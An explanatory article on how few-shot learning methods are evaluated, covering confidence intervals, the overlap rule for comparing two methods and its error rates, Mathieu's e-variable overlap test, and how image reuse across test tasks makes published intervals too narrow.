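# How the choice of statistical test changes which few-shot learning method is called better

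## How are few-shot methods tested, and what does the plus-or-minus figure mean?

Few-shot learning is a branch of machine learning that aims to recognise new categories from a handful of labelled examples. An ordinary image classifier learns from hundreds or thousands of pictures per category. A few-shot method has to sort new pictures into several categories that were absent from its training, using only one or perhaps five labelled pictures of each. The setting matters where labelled data are scarce, as with rare diseases. Most published work concerns images.

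Researchers rank few-shot methods by their average accuracy over many small test problems. A typical result is 79.59 ± 0.52, where the first number is the mean accuracy in percent and the second indicates how precisely the test estimates that mean. Competing methods often differ by a percentage point or less, so whether a paper reports an improvement or a tie can depend on how researchers calculated the second number and what rule they used to compare the results.

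### A single task

Each small test problem is called a task, or in many papers an episode. *Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), which presents a benchmark that pools ten image collections, gives the usual definition. A task's way is its number of classes, and its shot is the number of labelled examples of each class. The method learns from the labelled examples, called the support set, and then classifies other images of the same classes, called the query set. In a 5-way 5-shot task with 15 query images per class, the method learns from 25 labelled images and classifies 75 others. Random guessing would get about a fifth of them right.

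The classes in a test task come from a pool not used in training. *mini*-ImageNet, one of the two datasets the field long relied on, has 100 classes of 600 images each, with 64 classes for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing. A system can therefore learn a good deal about images in general before it is tested, and only the test classes are new to it.

Methods differ in what they do with the support set. Prototypical Networks convert each image into a list of numbers, average the lists within each class to get a "prototype", and assign each query image to the nearest prototype. Fine-tuning adjusts the network's weights on the support images for each new task. Every method is scored only on the labels it predicts.

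Accuracy on a single task is very weak evidence of how good a method is. In *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested DINOv2-small, a pretrained vision network, on satellite photographs. With one labelled example per class, the 95% interval for accuracy on a single task ran from below 50% to above 80%, because accuracy depended on which examples were drawn. Luo and colleagues criticize earlier studies of pretrained models for averaging one to three tasks and reporting no error bars, since a different random seed could then change the ranking of the methods.

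### The evaluation loop

The remedy is to run many tasks and average. Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, write out the predominant procedure line by line:

1. Draw the classes at random from the test pool, five of them for a 5-way task.
2. Shuffle the images of each class and take as many as the task needs. The first few go to the support set and the rest to the query set.
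3. Give the method the support set and let it build its classifier.
4. Run the classifier on the query images and record the fraction it gets right. That fraction is the task's score.
5. Start again with a fresh draw of classes and images, and continue until there are *T* scores.
6. Average the scores, measure their spread, and print the mean with its plus-or-minus figure.

Benchmarks differ in the first two steps. Meta-Dataset mostly draws between 5 and 50 classes per task, with unequal numbers of support images per class and up to 500 in total. FewTrans, Luo and colleagues' benchmark, draws 2 to 15 classes for most of its datasets and allows at most 10 labelled examples per class. The arithmetic is the same from step 4 onwards.

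Few-shot methods are usually tested on 600 tasks, the number Triantafillou and colleagues recommended in 2019. FewTrans uses 600 tasks on each of its ten datasets. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026) reports 52.81 ± 0.85 on 1-shot *mini*-ImageNet over 600 tasks, and *ALPINE* (2026) runs 600 for each of five random seeds. Some applied work uses fewer. *Few-Shot Learning Pipeline for Monkeypox Skin Disease Classification Using CNN Feature Extractors* (Rashid, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) averages results over 100 tasks per configuration.

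### From 600 scores to one figure

Call the scores $A_1, \dots, A_T$ and their mean $\bar{A}$. The standard deviation measures how far individual scores typically lie from that mean:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(A_t-\bar{A})^2}$$

The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of tasks, $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$. It estimates how much the mean would vary if someone repeated the whole test with new tasks. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) uses a medical example to show that the formula works. Blood sugar in a sample of 36 people had a standard deviation of 30 mg/dL, so the formula gives a standard error of 30/6 = 5 mg/dL. Over 10,000 simulated repeats of the study, the means had a standard deviation of 5.01 mg/dL.

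The mean of many independent scores is nearly normally distributed, and a normal quantity falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre 95% of the time. The 95% confidence interval is therefore $\bar{A} \pm 1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{T}$, and the number after the plus-or-minus sign is half the interval's width. For small numbers of tasks, Student's *t*-distribution gives a slightly larger multiplier, about 1.98 for 100 tasks and 2.09 for 20.

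Running the formula backwards gives the spread of scores across tasks. The 79.59 ± 0.52 above comes from Lafargue and colleagues, who tested CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned images, on photographs of textures, fitting a simple linear classifier to each support set. They ran 600 tasks, each 5-way and 5-shot with 15 query images per class. Dividing 0.52 by 1.96 gives a standard error of 0.265 points, and multiplying that by $\sqrt{600}$, about 24.5, gives a standard deviation of 6.5 points, more than ten times the half-width. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, about one task in three has a score outside the range from 73% to 86%.

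Some of that spread comes from having only 75 query images. Each image is worth 1.33 points, and the random choice of images can account for a standard deviation of at most about 4.7 points at this level of accuracy. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of at least 4.5 points, which comes from the draw of classes and support examples. Some sets of five textures are harder to tell apart than others, and some support images represent their class badly.

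Working backward in the same way from the intervals for other datasets in that study gives a standard deviation of about 3 points for flowers, where scores have little room to vary because CLIP gets 98% right, and about 11 points for fungi. Rashid and colleagues report 0.624 ± 0.006, or 62.4% ± 0.6 points, for their best network on 6-way 10-shot tasks. Over 100 tasks, that implies a standard deviation of about 3 points. Yet they describe 50 query images per task, and drawing 50 new images for each task would by itself give a standard deviation of roughly 5 to 7 points. Perhaps the 50 is a count per class, or the same images were used in every task, but the interval alone isn't enough to tell.

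A ± figure or a shaded band may show a 95% confidence interval, a standard deviation or a standard error. *Vision-Language Model-Based Phase-OTDR Event Classification* (2026), on recognising events such as knocking or walking from vibrations in an optical fibre, reports 96.81 ± 0.42% over 20 draws of the support set, where 0.42 is the standard deviation across draws. The standard error is 0.09, and the 95% interval runs from 96.61 to 97.00, a half-width of about 0.2. *Decompose, Compare, and Decide* (2026) tests language models that accept images over 1,000 tasks per dataset, and the shaded bands in its accuracy plots extend one standard error either side. With large samples, such a band is only a 68% interval, as *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* points out. Reading both as 95% intervals makes the first result look less than half as precise as it is, and the second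 about twice as precise.

### What the 95% refers to

The figure 79.59 ± 0.52 gives a 95% confidence interval from 79.07 to 80.11. The 95% means that if researchers computed such intervals over and over, and every assumption behind them held, 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, reject reading it as the probability that the true accuracy lies in this particular interval, because the true accuracy either lies inside it or does not. Assigning a probability to one interval requires a further assumption about which values were plausible before the data came in.

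A second mistake is to think that most task scores fall within the interval. In the texture example, each score is a whole number of correct answers out of 75, and only one possible score, 60 out of 75, lies between 79.07% and 80.11%. Under ideal conditions, the interval has about an 83% chance of containing the mean from a repeat of the same experiment, not the 95% people expect, because the repeat has its own sampling error.

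People who use confidence intervals professionally often make these mistakes. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and clinicians read statistical results. In one of them, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% interval, and about 2% recognised all six as false. More experienced participants did no better. Other researchers later criticised the questionnaire's design, so the exact figure is less reliable than the general pattern, which appeared in about a dozen studies of confidence intervals.

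The formula for the standard error assumes that the tasks are independent, meaning that the score on one task gives no information about the luck of the draw in another. The variance of the mean then equals the variance of one score divided by *T*. If scores tend to rise and fall together, the formula understates the uncertainty in an average over 600 tasks. The usual loop draws every task from the same pool of images, so one image can appear in several tasks, which limits the kinds of luck the interval covers. The loop also tests a single trained network, so its scores do not show how a second training run from a different random start would have come out. That is a reason to repeat the evaluation across seeds, as *ALPINE* does.

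### The vocabulary of a comparison

A confidence interval describes one mean, so researchers use a hypothesis test to decide between two methods.

The null hypothesis is the assumption under test, here usually that the two methods have the same mean accuracy. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from that hypothesis as the one observed, if the hypothesis and the calculation's other assumptions were true. Suppose two methods are tested on independent sets of 600 tasks, each with a standard error of 0.265 points, as in the texture example, and their means differ by one point. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.265^2+0.265^2}$, or 0.375, so the gap is 2.67 standard errors and the p-value is about 0.008. This does not mean that the methods have a 0.8% chance of being equal, because the calculation assumes that they are.

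By convention, researchers call a difference significant if the p-value is at most 0.05, a threshold they should fix before seeing the data. A 95% interval for the difference between two methods contains exactly the differences that a test at 0.05 would not reject, so the difference is significant if the interval excludes zero. Seeing whether the two methods' separate intervals overlap is a different and cruder check.

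A test can go wrong in two ways. A false positive (Type I error) occurs when the test finds a difference between two methods that are equally good. With a threshold of 0.05, and with all assumptions met, this happens in 5% of comparisons between equal methods. The share of significant differences in the literature that are false can differ from 5%, because it also depends on how many of the compared methods were equal to begin with. A missed difference (Type II error) occurs when one method really is better but the test does not detect it.

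Power is the probability, calculated before the experiment, that the test will detect a real difference of a given size. In the two-method example, the test would detect a true gap of one point about 76% of the time, but a gap of half a point, the size of many published improvements, only about 27% of the time. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that two methods are equal, since often the experiment was just too small to tell them apart. Here, "tie" means only that nobody has established a difference.

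Limited power also makes conclusions vary from one paper to the next. Greenland and colleagues consider two studies of the same real effect, each with 80% power. Both reach significance at most 64% of the time. In 32% of cases only one does, and readers will probably think the studies contradict each other, although both measured the same thing in the same way.

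## What does it show when two confidence intervals overlap?

A results table in a few-shot paper typically gives a separate mean and confidence interval for each method. Readers then apply the overlap rule, treating the method with the higher mean as better if the two intervals are apart and the result as a tie if they overlap.

Suppose researchers run two methods on separate sets of 600 tasks and get 79.59 ± 0.52 and 80.59 ± 0.52. The intervals, 79.07 to 80.11 and 80.07 to 81.11, overlap by 0.04 points, so the methods are tied under the overlap rule. Yet the p-value for this one-point gap is about 0.008. The two results differ because the overlap rule is itself a kind of significance test, and a much stricter one than most of its users intend.

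### The error rate of the overlap rule

Suppose two methods are evaluated on independent tasks and their means have the same standard error $s$. Each 95% interval extends $1.96s$ to either side of its mean, so the intervals separate only when the means are more than $3.92s$ apart. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{s^2+s^2} = \sqrt{2}s$, so the difference is significant at the 0.05 level once it exceeds $1.96\sqrt{2}s \approx 2.77s$. When the means are between $2.77s$ and $3.92s$ apart, the intervals overlap even though the difference is significant.

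The overlap rule compares the difference between two means with the sum of their intervals' half-widths, as if one mean had come out as low as it plausibly could and the other as high as it could. Independent errors are seldom both that extreme in opposite directions, so the test combines the standard errors as $\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}$, which is always smaller than $s_1+s_2$. A difference can therefore be significant while the intervals still overlap. Holopainen and Sarlin (2015) make this point in a footnote to *Toward robust early-warning models*, which compares twelve methods of predicting banking crises in Europe.

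If the methods are equally good, the gap divided by $1.41s$ behaves like a standard normal variable, and it has to exceed $3.92/1.41 = 2.77$ for the intervals to separate. That gives a false-positive rate of about 0.6%, roughly a ninth of the 5% that people expect from 95% intervals. MacGregor-Fors and Payton (2013), in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, found nearly the same rate by simulation with skewed data. In a typical run, they drew 10,000 pairs of samples, each pair from a single population, and the two 95% intervals overlapped 99.46% of the time.

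The overlap rule gives few false positives, but it misses more real differences than a test of the difference does. With the standard errors above, the rule detects a true gap of one point about 46% of the time, compared with 76% for the test, and a gap of half a point about 7% of the time, compared with 27%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a given gap, a researcher needs about 1.66 times as many tasks with the overlap rule as with the test, or roughly 1,000 instead of 600.

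### Overlap thresholds and 83% intervals

One fix is to allow some overlap. When the difference is just significant at the 0.05 level, the means are $2.77s$ apart, so the intervals overlap by $3.92s - 2.77s = 1.15s$. This is 0.59 (exactly $2-\sqrt{2}$) of the half-width, $1.96s$. Calling a tie only when the overlap exceeds 0.59 of a half-width therefore gives the same results as the test.

Cumming and Finch, in *Inference by Eye* (2005), rounded this to a rule for reading graphs in psychology journals. If the 95% intervals of two independent means overlap by no more than about half their average half-width, the p-value is below 0.05. If they do not overlap at all, it is below 0.01. In their worked example, two groups of 30 and 34 people have half-widths of 28.0 and 30.8. The intervals overlap by 17.0, or 0.58 of the average half-width, and the p-value is 0.047. With large groups of equal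 size, an overlap of exactly half the average half-width gives a p-value of 0.038, and intervals that just touch give 0.006.

The table applies several thresholds to one gap between two methods' means. Both confidence intervals have a half-width of 0.52 points, as in the example above, but the means are now 0.8 points apart, so the intervals overlap by 0.46 of a half-width. The p-value for this gap is 0.033.

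| Overlap allowed, as a share of the half-width | Smallest gap that counts, in standard errors | Smallest gap that counts, in points | False-positive rate | Verdict on a gap of 0.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the overlap rule) | 3.92 | 1.04 | 0.6% | tie |
| 0.25 | 3.43 | 0.91 | 1.5% | tie |
| 0.50 (Cumming and Finch) | 2.94 | 0.78 | 3.8% | better |
| 0.59 (same as the test at 0.05) | 2.77 | 0.74 | 5.0% | better |
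| 0.75 | 2.45 | 0.65 | 8.3% | better |
| 1.00 | 1.96 | 0.52 | 16.6% | better |

The data are the same in every row. The last row shows the habit of calling two methods different when each mean lies outside the other's interval. This has a false-positive rate more than three times the conventional one, though it may look reasonable.

The other repair is to keep the simple rule and shorten the intervals. If each interval reaches $a \times s$ from its mean, two intervals just touch when the gap is $2as$. Setting that equal to $2.77s$ gives $a = 1.386$, and an interval of that length has a confidence level of 83.4%, the figure that Said (2014), in *Independent t tests and the 83 confidence interval*, recommends for judging significance by eye. The number is the same as the chance that a 95% interval contains the mean from a repeat of the experiment, because both come from dividing 1.96 by the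 square root of two. MacGregor-Fors and Payton tried the method on 48 skewed distributions and found that levels between 83% and 85% matched a test at 0.05 best. (The multiplier they print for an 84% interval, 1.372, actually belongs to 83%.)

In real few-shot comparisons, the verdict can depend on the threshold. Lafargue and colleagues report 75.79 ± 0.66 for CLIP and 74.54 ± 0.68 for DINO, another pretrained network, on a dataset of crowd-sourced drawings, using the same kind of linear classifier on top of each. The intervals overlap by 0.09 points, so the two tie under the overlap rule. If the two sets of tasks were independent, the p-value would be about 0.01.

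### Intervals of different lengths

The figures 0.59 and 83% hold only for equal standard errors. In general, two intervals touch exactly at the edge of significance when each reaches

$$a = 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}{s_1+s_2}$$

standard errors from its mean. Miratrix, in *Calibrating error bars to ease group comparisons*, works this out for a control group and four other groups of very different sizes. The multiplier is 1.39 for a group with the same standard error as the control, 1.46 where the standard error is twice as large, and 1.64 where it is about 4.4 times as large. The next table gives the consequences for each rule.

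| Larger standard error divided by the smaller | Matching confidence level | Matching overlap threshold, as a share of the average half-width | False-positive rate, 95% intervals apart | False-positive rate, 83% intervals apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 0.59 | 0.6% | 5% |
| 2 | 86% | 0.51 | 0.9% | 6% |
| 4.4 | 90% | 0.33 | 1.9% | 10% |
| very large | 95% | 0 | 5% | 17% |

If one interval is far longer than the other, the short one is almost a fixed point, and the ordinary overlap rule becomes a correct test at the 0.05 level, while the 83% intervals become too lenient. Cumming and Finch restrict their rule to half-widths that differ by no more than a factor of two, because at larger ratios it would give too many false positives. In the table, the correct threshold at a ratio of two is 0.51, almost exactly the 0.5 they recommend.

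In few-shot learning, the ratio of two methods' standard errors can be large when their scores come from different papers. If the scores have the same spread across tasks, but one team ran 600 tasks and the other 10,000, the standard errors differ by a factor of about four. Within one paper, where every method runs on the same number of tasks, the ratio is usually close to one.

This problem is harder for a graph with many means, because each pair may need its own multiplier and the graph can show only one set of bars. Goldstein and Healy (1995), in *The Graphical Presentation of a Collection of Means*, addressed it for tables of school performance, where parents and officials will each want to compare a few different schools. They proposed drawing the intervals so that the false-positive rate is right on average over the comparisons, though the rate for any single pair may be somewhat higher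 or lower. Miratrix suggests that 80% intervals, drawn as thick bars inside the 95% ones, may be good enough for a rough look. With equal standard errors, judging by whether the 80% intervals overlap gives a false-positive rate of 7%.

### How researchers read the bars

Many people believe that two confidence intervals that just touch mark the edge of significance. In *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, Schenker and Gentleman (2001) compared checking for overlap with the standard test and reported that many medical researchers treat non-overlap as equivalent to significance at 0.05.

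For *Researchers Misunderstand Confidence Intervals and Standard Error Bars* (2005), Belia, Fidler and colleagues invited researchers who had published in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medicine to a web page that showed two means with error bars. Each participant adjusted the figure until the two means looked just significantly different at 0.05, and 473 people gave usable answers. According to R-bloggers' *How to tell when error bars correspond to a significant p-value* (2012), the average placement corresponded to a p-value of 0.009 when the bars were 95% intervals and 0.109 when they were standard errors. Participants from the three disciplines did about equally badly.

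Those two p-values probably come from one habit, although the mistakes are in opposite directions. For large groups with equal standard errors, a p-value of 0.009 means that the 95% intervals overlap by about a tenth of a half-width, and a p-value of 0.109 means that the standard-error bars are about a quarter of a standard error apart. The average participant therefore put the bars nearly end to end in both versions, although a 95% bar is about twice as long as a standard-error bar.

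The second mistake matters for few-shot papers that shade one standard error around each curve, as *Decompose, Compare, and Decide* does. Two such bands separate when the means are more than two standard errors apart, which happens in about 16% of comparisons between equal methods. Cumming and Finch advise readers to look for a gap of about one standard error between the bars before inferring significance.

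More recent literature suggests that the misreading persists. Lytsy and colleagues list it as the "confidence interval overlap fallacy" and cite surveys of 491 Australian students from 2005 under that heading. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* (2026), a guide for ecologists, still warns authors and reviewers that overlap does not make a difference non-significant.

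### Why separation is enough and overlap is not

Lafargue and colleagues defend one half of the overlap rule with a short calculation. Suppose the interval for method 1 lies entirely below the interval for method 2. They give the true accuracy of method 1 a 0.975 probability of lying below the top of its interval, since this leaves out only the 2.5% in the upper tail, and the true accuracy of method 2 a 0.975 probability of lying above the bottom of its interval. If both are true, method 2 is better, and the probability of both is $0.975^2 = 0.9506$, just over 95%.

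The calculation assigns probabilities to two particular intervals after the data are in, but a confidence level describes how often intervals from repeated experiments contain the true value. If two methods have the same true accuracy, their intervals can fail to overlap only if at least one of them misses that accuracy. For independent 95% intervals, at least one misses in $1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%$ of experiments. This reasoning therefore shows only that the false-positive rate is at most about 10%, not 5%.

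If two 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, a test at 0.05 will also find the difference significant, for the reason in Holopainen and Sarlin's footnote. The means are then more than $1.96(s_1+s_2)$ apart, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their standard errors, and the standard error of the difference can never exceed $s_1+s_2$, even if the two methods' scores are correlated. Miratrix mentions that Radean (2023) found exceptions, in which the intervals did not overlap but the interval for the difference included zero. Given the algebra, this can happen only when the intervals and the test use different multipliers or different estimates of the standard error. A more serious limit is that comparing two intervals accounts only for the sources of random variation that the intervals cover.

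The other half of the overlap rule can't be defended in this way. Nava-Muñoz, Graff Guerrero and Escalante (2023), in *Comparison of classifiers in challenge scheme*, write that if the intervals of two means overlap, "this is enough to conclude that there is no significant difference". Their data contradict this. They re-analysed a 2021 competition in which ten teams tried to detect offensive tweets in Mexican Spanish. Teams were scored on F1, which is high only if a program finds most of the offensive tweets and raises few false alarms. They resampled the 2,182 test tweets 10,000 times to get a 95% interval for each team.

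NLPCIC, the team with the highest F1 score, had an interval from 0.686 to 0.744, and UMUTeam had one from 0.639 to 0.701. The two overlap by about 0.5 of a half-width, and a test that treats the scores as independent gives a p-value of about 0.04. The paper also reports an interval for the difference itself, from 0.016 to 0.074, which excludes zero. For another team, CIMATGTO, the overlap was 0.79 of a half-width and the independent test gives a p-value of about 0.09, yet the interval for the difference again excluded zero. This is because every team classified the same tweets, so their scores rose and fell together and the difference varied less than the separate intervals suggest.

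Two methods can differ even when their confidence intervals overlap completely. If both score 79.59 ± 0.52 on separate sets of tasks, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.74 to +0.74 points. To show that two methods are equal for practical purposes, researchers need an equivalence test with a margin fixed in advance.

### Mathieu's overlap test

The arithmetic so far assumes that the means are nearly normal and the standard errors are known or well estimated. Mathieu (2025), in *Visual tests using several safe confidence intervals*, drops both assumptions and constructs wider intervals for which the plain overlap rule has proven error limits. The data have to be independent and bounded, and task accuracies are bounded between 0 and 1.

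The construction uses e-variables. An e-variable is a quantity computed from the data that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It can be thought of as the money a gambler ends with after starting with one euro and betting against the null hypothesis, at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. In that case the gambler expects no profit, so the chance of ending with 20 euros or more is at most 1 in 20. A large value is therefore evidence against the hypothesis.

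To get an interval, Mathieu treats every possible mean $z$ as a null hypothesis and computes

$$E_n(z)=\tfrac12\max\left(\prod_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(1+W_t(X_t-z)\bigr),\ \prod_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(1-W_t(X_t-z)\bigr)\right)$$

from the scores $X_1,\dots,X_n$. The first product grows when scores tend to come out above $z$, and the second grows when they come out below it. $W_t$ is the size of the bet on score $t$, which the researcher must settle before seeing that score. An interval with confidence $1-\alpha$ contains every $z$ for which $E_n(z)$ is below $1/\alpha$. Suppose every task scores 0.8 and every bet is 1. Against the hypothesis that the true mean is 0.5, each task multiplies the first product by 1.3. After 11 tasks $E_n$ is about 9, and after 12 it is about 11.6, so at that point 0.5 drops out of the 90% interval.

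With an ordinary interval, a researcher who checks after every few tasks and stops when the result looks good will get too many false positives. Mathieu's intervals allow this checking if the researcher chooses each bet using only earlier scores. The probability that the interval ever excludes the true mean as scores accumulate is then at most $\alpha$.

Mathieu's test decides whether the first mean is lower than, equal to, or higher than the second, where "lower" and "higher" mean by more than a minimum difference $\Delta$ that the researcher chooses beforehand. The fixed-sample version declares a winner if the two intervals don't overlap and declares the means equal if they do. When the means are equal, the intervals can be apart only if at least one misses its true mean, so the false-positive rate is at most $2\alpha$. Mathieu proves that, for large samples, the chance of wrongly declaring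 a particular method better is at most about $\alpha^{3/2}$. At $\alpha = 0.05$, this limits the total for both directions to about 2.2%, compared with 10% from the simpler argument. When there is a real difference, the probability of picking the wrong winner is roughly $\alpha^2$.

The fixed-sample version has no comparable protection against missed differences. Its "equal" verdict has an error bound only if the true difference is larger than the lengths of the two intervals combined, and with small samples there is no useful bound at all. It has the same weakness as the ordinary overlap rule. The sequential version removes it by refusing to declare equality too early:

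1. Collect a starting batch of scores from both methods.
2. Collect one more score, from either method.
3. If the intervals are apart, stop and declare the method with the higher interval better.
4. If they overlap and together span no more than $\Delta$, stop and declare the methods equal.
5. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

The test calls two methods "equal" only when both intervals fit inside a stretch of length $\Delta$. If the true means differ by more than $\Delta$, they can't both be inside that stretch, so at least one interval has missed its mean. The probability of that is at most $2\alpha$, which limits how often the test misses such a difference. Unlike an ordinary tie, an "equal" result is therefore evidence that the methods are within $\Delta$ of each other.

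Mathieu simulated the sequential and fixed-sample versions 5,000 times with $\alpha = 0.1$. In one setting, with right-or-wrong outcomes and success rates of 50% and 60%, the sequential test picked the better one in 99.86% of runs and needed an average of 2,112 outcomes across both sides. When the two rates were equal, it correctly found them equal in 99.7% of runs, after an average of 3,089 outcomes. With 1,000 outcomes per side, the fixed-sample version missed the ten-point difference in 15% of runs. An ordinary test at 0.05 on the same amount of data would miss it about 0.5% of the time.

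This loss of power is the main objection to using the method for few-shot comparisons. In the texture example, with 600 tasks and a standard deviation of 6.5 points, Mathieu's fixed-sample formula at its most cautious setting gives a 95% interval of about three points to either side, compared with 0.52 for the ordinary interval. Two methods would have to differ by more than six points for their intervals to separate. A tuning constant shortens the intervals when scores are known to cluster tightly, but weakens the bound on false positives. With the value Mathieu used for scores from Atari games, the half-width would still be about 1.4 points. He accepts that a direct two-sample test is more powerful, and recommends the overlap test mainly for work in which presentation matters. The bounds apply to one pair of methods at a time, so they do not hold when a reader scans a plot of ten intervals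 for any two that don't overlap.

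## What randomness does the interval cover?

The calculation of the 0.52-point half-width in the texture example assumes independent scores, but the usual loop samples images with replacement. It returns every image to the pool after each task, so an image can appear in several tasks, though never twice in the same one.

Tasks drawn from a small dataset reuse images heavily. The textures in the running example come from the Describable Textures Dataset (DTD), whose test split in Meta-Dataset has 840 images. Luo and colleagues describe the full dataset as having 47 classes and 5,640 images, or 120 per class, so the test split amounts to seven classes. Each task uses 100 images, 20 from each of five classes. At most eight tasks can be drawn without sharing images, and a run of 600 tasks uses each image about 71 times on average. Any two tasks have at least three classes in common and share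 an average of about 12 images.

Suppose one of the 840 photographs is mislabelled. It appears in about 71 tasks and lowers the score of most of them. If the people who assembled DTD had picked another photograph, those scores would have been slightly higher. Scores from the same collection therefore rise and fall together.

Whether the tasks are independent depends on what one treats as random. If the 840 images are fixed, the computer draws each task independently, and the formula for the standard error is right. If the images are a sample from all the photographs of textures that someone might have taken, the tasks are dependent, and the formula omits the covariance between them.

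### Splitting the variance

Let $D$ be the test set, and let $a(D)$ be the average accuracy a method would reach over every possible task drawn from it. The mean $\bar{A}$ over $T$ tasks differs from $a(D)$ because only some tasks were drawn, and $a(D)$ differs from the accuracy on all such images because only some images were collected. The two errors add up as variances:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{A}) = \operatorname{Var}\bigl(a(D)\bigr) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_D^2]}{T}$$

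Here $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance of task scores within one dataset. The second term comes from the random draw of tasks and shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. The first term comes from the random draw of the dataset and does not depend on $T$, so sampling more tasks does not reduce it.

Xu, Zhu and Shao (2022), in *On Variance Estimation of Random Forests with Infinite-Order U-statistics*, use the same split for a random forest, which averages many decision trees, each built from a random subset of one dataset. A tree plays the part of a task. They trace the dataset term to the observations that subsets share:

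$$\operatorname{Var}\bigl(a(D)\bigr) = \sum_{d=1}^{k} p_d\,\xi_d$$

In this formula, $k$ is the size of each subset, $p_d$ is the probability that two random subsets have exactly $d$ observations in common, and $\xi_d$ is the covariance between the scores of two such subsets. For subsets of 100 from 840 images, most pairs share between 6 and 18 images. Few-shot tasks also share classes, which adds covariance that this formula does not include.

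The spread among the 600 scores estimates $\sigma_D^2$, so the published half-width covers only the second term. Even a small dataset term can make it much too small. If $a(D)$ had a standard deviation of one point, the correlation between two tasks' scores would be only about 0.02, but the correct half-width would be 2.0 points instead of 0.52. Running 60,000 tasks would shrink the published half-width to 0.05, but those tasks would use the same 840 images about 7,000 times each.

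Lafargue and colleagues call the usual confidence interval closed because it gives the range of results to expect from new tasks drawn from the same data. An open interval gives the range to expect from new data of the same kind.

### Sampling without replacement

To get an open interval, they changed the sampler so that no image serves twice:

1. Check that at least five classes (for a 5-way task) still have enough unused images for a support set and a query set. If not, stop.
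2. Pick five of those classes at random.
3. Draw the support and query images from each class, and remove them from the pool.
4. Go back to step 1.
5. Score the method on every task, average the scores, and compute the half-width with Student's *t*-distribution.

The number of tasks now depends on the size of the dataset, not on the researcher's choice. On DTD, CLIP with logistic regression (the linear classifier of the earlier example) scored 79.59 ± 0.52 with the closed interval and 84.00 ± 4.50 with the open one. Across the two networks and two methods compared, the half-widths on DTD are 0.51 to 0.56 points for closed intervals and 4.50 to 5.76 for open ones.

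The sampler found seven tasks, judging by the printed means. All four (84.00, 80.76, 86.10 and 84.19) correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 525, which is seven tasks of 75 query images. The random choice of classes apparently left too few full classes for an eighth. With seven tasks, the multiplier is 2.45 instead of 1.96, so the open half-widths imply a standard deviation across tasks of 4.9 to 6.2 points, slightly less than in the closed runs. The open interval is therefore wider almost entirely because it is based on only seven scores.

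This also means the open interval overstates the uncertainty of the usual 600-task mean. Averaging over many overlapping subsets uses the data more fully than one pass over a few disjoint ones, and Xu and colleagues start from the classical result that the average over all subsets has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimate. So 79.59 is probably a better estimate of CLIP's accuracy on these textures than 84.00. When it is used to estimate accuracy on new photographs, its uncertainty lies somewhere between the two half-widths.

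Xu and colleagues estimate how much of a score's variance comes from the dataset. They split the data into disjoint subsets, score each one, then reshuffle and repeat. With textures, 75 passes of eight tasks would make the usual 600. Tasks within a pass share no images, so the spread between them estimates the full variance of a score. The spread among all 600 estimates roughly the variance with the dataset held fixed. Subtracting the second from the first leaves approximately the dataset's contribution. This is a small difference between two large numbers and can come out negative, which the paper handles by smoothing. The theory also assumes independent observations, whereas few-shot images come grouped in classes, so benchmark designers would have to adapt it before relying on the result.

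### Nine datasets compared

Lafargue and colleagues ran both samplers on nine of Meta-Dataset's ten datasets, leaving out ImageNet. The table gives their results for CLIP with logistic regression. The last column averages the ratio over both networks and both methods.

| Dataset | Test images | Average uses of each image in 600 tasks | Closed interval | Open interval | Open half-width divided by closed |
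|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | 840 | 71 | 79.59 ± 0.52 | 84.00 ± 4.50 | 9.8 |
| VGG Flower | 1,425 | 42 | 98.30 ± 0.23 | 99.39 ± 0.84 | 5.6 |
| Aircraft | 1,500 | 40 | 75.79 ± 0.85 | 69.90 ± 5.59 | 6.3 |
| CUB (birds) | 1,770 | 34 | 96.85 ± 0.28 | 97.24 ± 1.88 | 7.8 |
| Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 13,180 | 4.6 | 90.55 ± 0.49 | 91.04 ± 0.89 | 1.9 |
| Fungi | 13,463 | 4.5 | 70.86 ± 0.88 | 74.78 ± 1.89 | 2.0 |
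| Traffic Signs | 39,252 | 1.5 | 82.99 ± 0.87 | 77.02 ± 0.92 | 1.2 |
| MSCOCO (common objects) | 151,545 | 0.4 | 72.27 ± 0.78 | 67.97 ± 0.63 | 0.8 |
| Quickdraw (drawings) | 7,710,295 | 0.008 | 75.79 ± 0.66 | 75.54 ± 0.36 | 0.55 |

The paper's text reverses the overall comparison. It states that closed intervals are on average 3.8 times larger than open ones, but over the 36 pairs of half-widths in its results, the open intervals average 4.0 times the closed ones. The abstract of the version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* agrees with these results, describing the usual way of computing intervals as a "notable underestimation". The difference between 3.8 and 4.0 may come from a third few-shot method, nearest class centroid, which the 36 pairs leave out.

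An average summarizes the ratios poorly because they range from 0.55 to 11.3. For most of the datasets, the ratio is close to the square root of the number of times each image appears across 600 tasks. On Aircraft, each image appears about 40 times, and the square root of 40 is 6.3. This follows from the standard-error formula, because the number of tasks without reuse is roughly 600 divided by the number of times each image appears.

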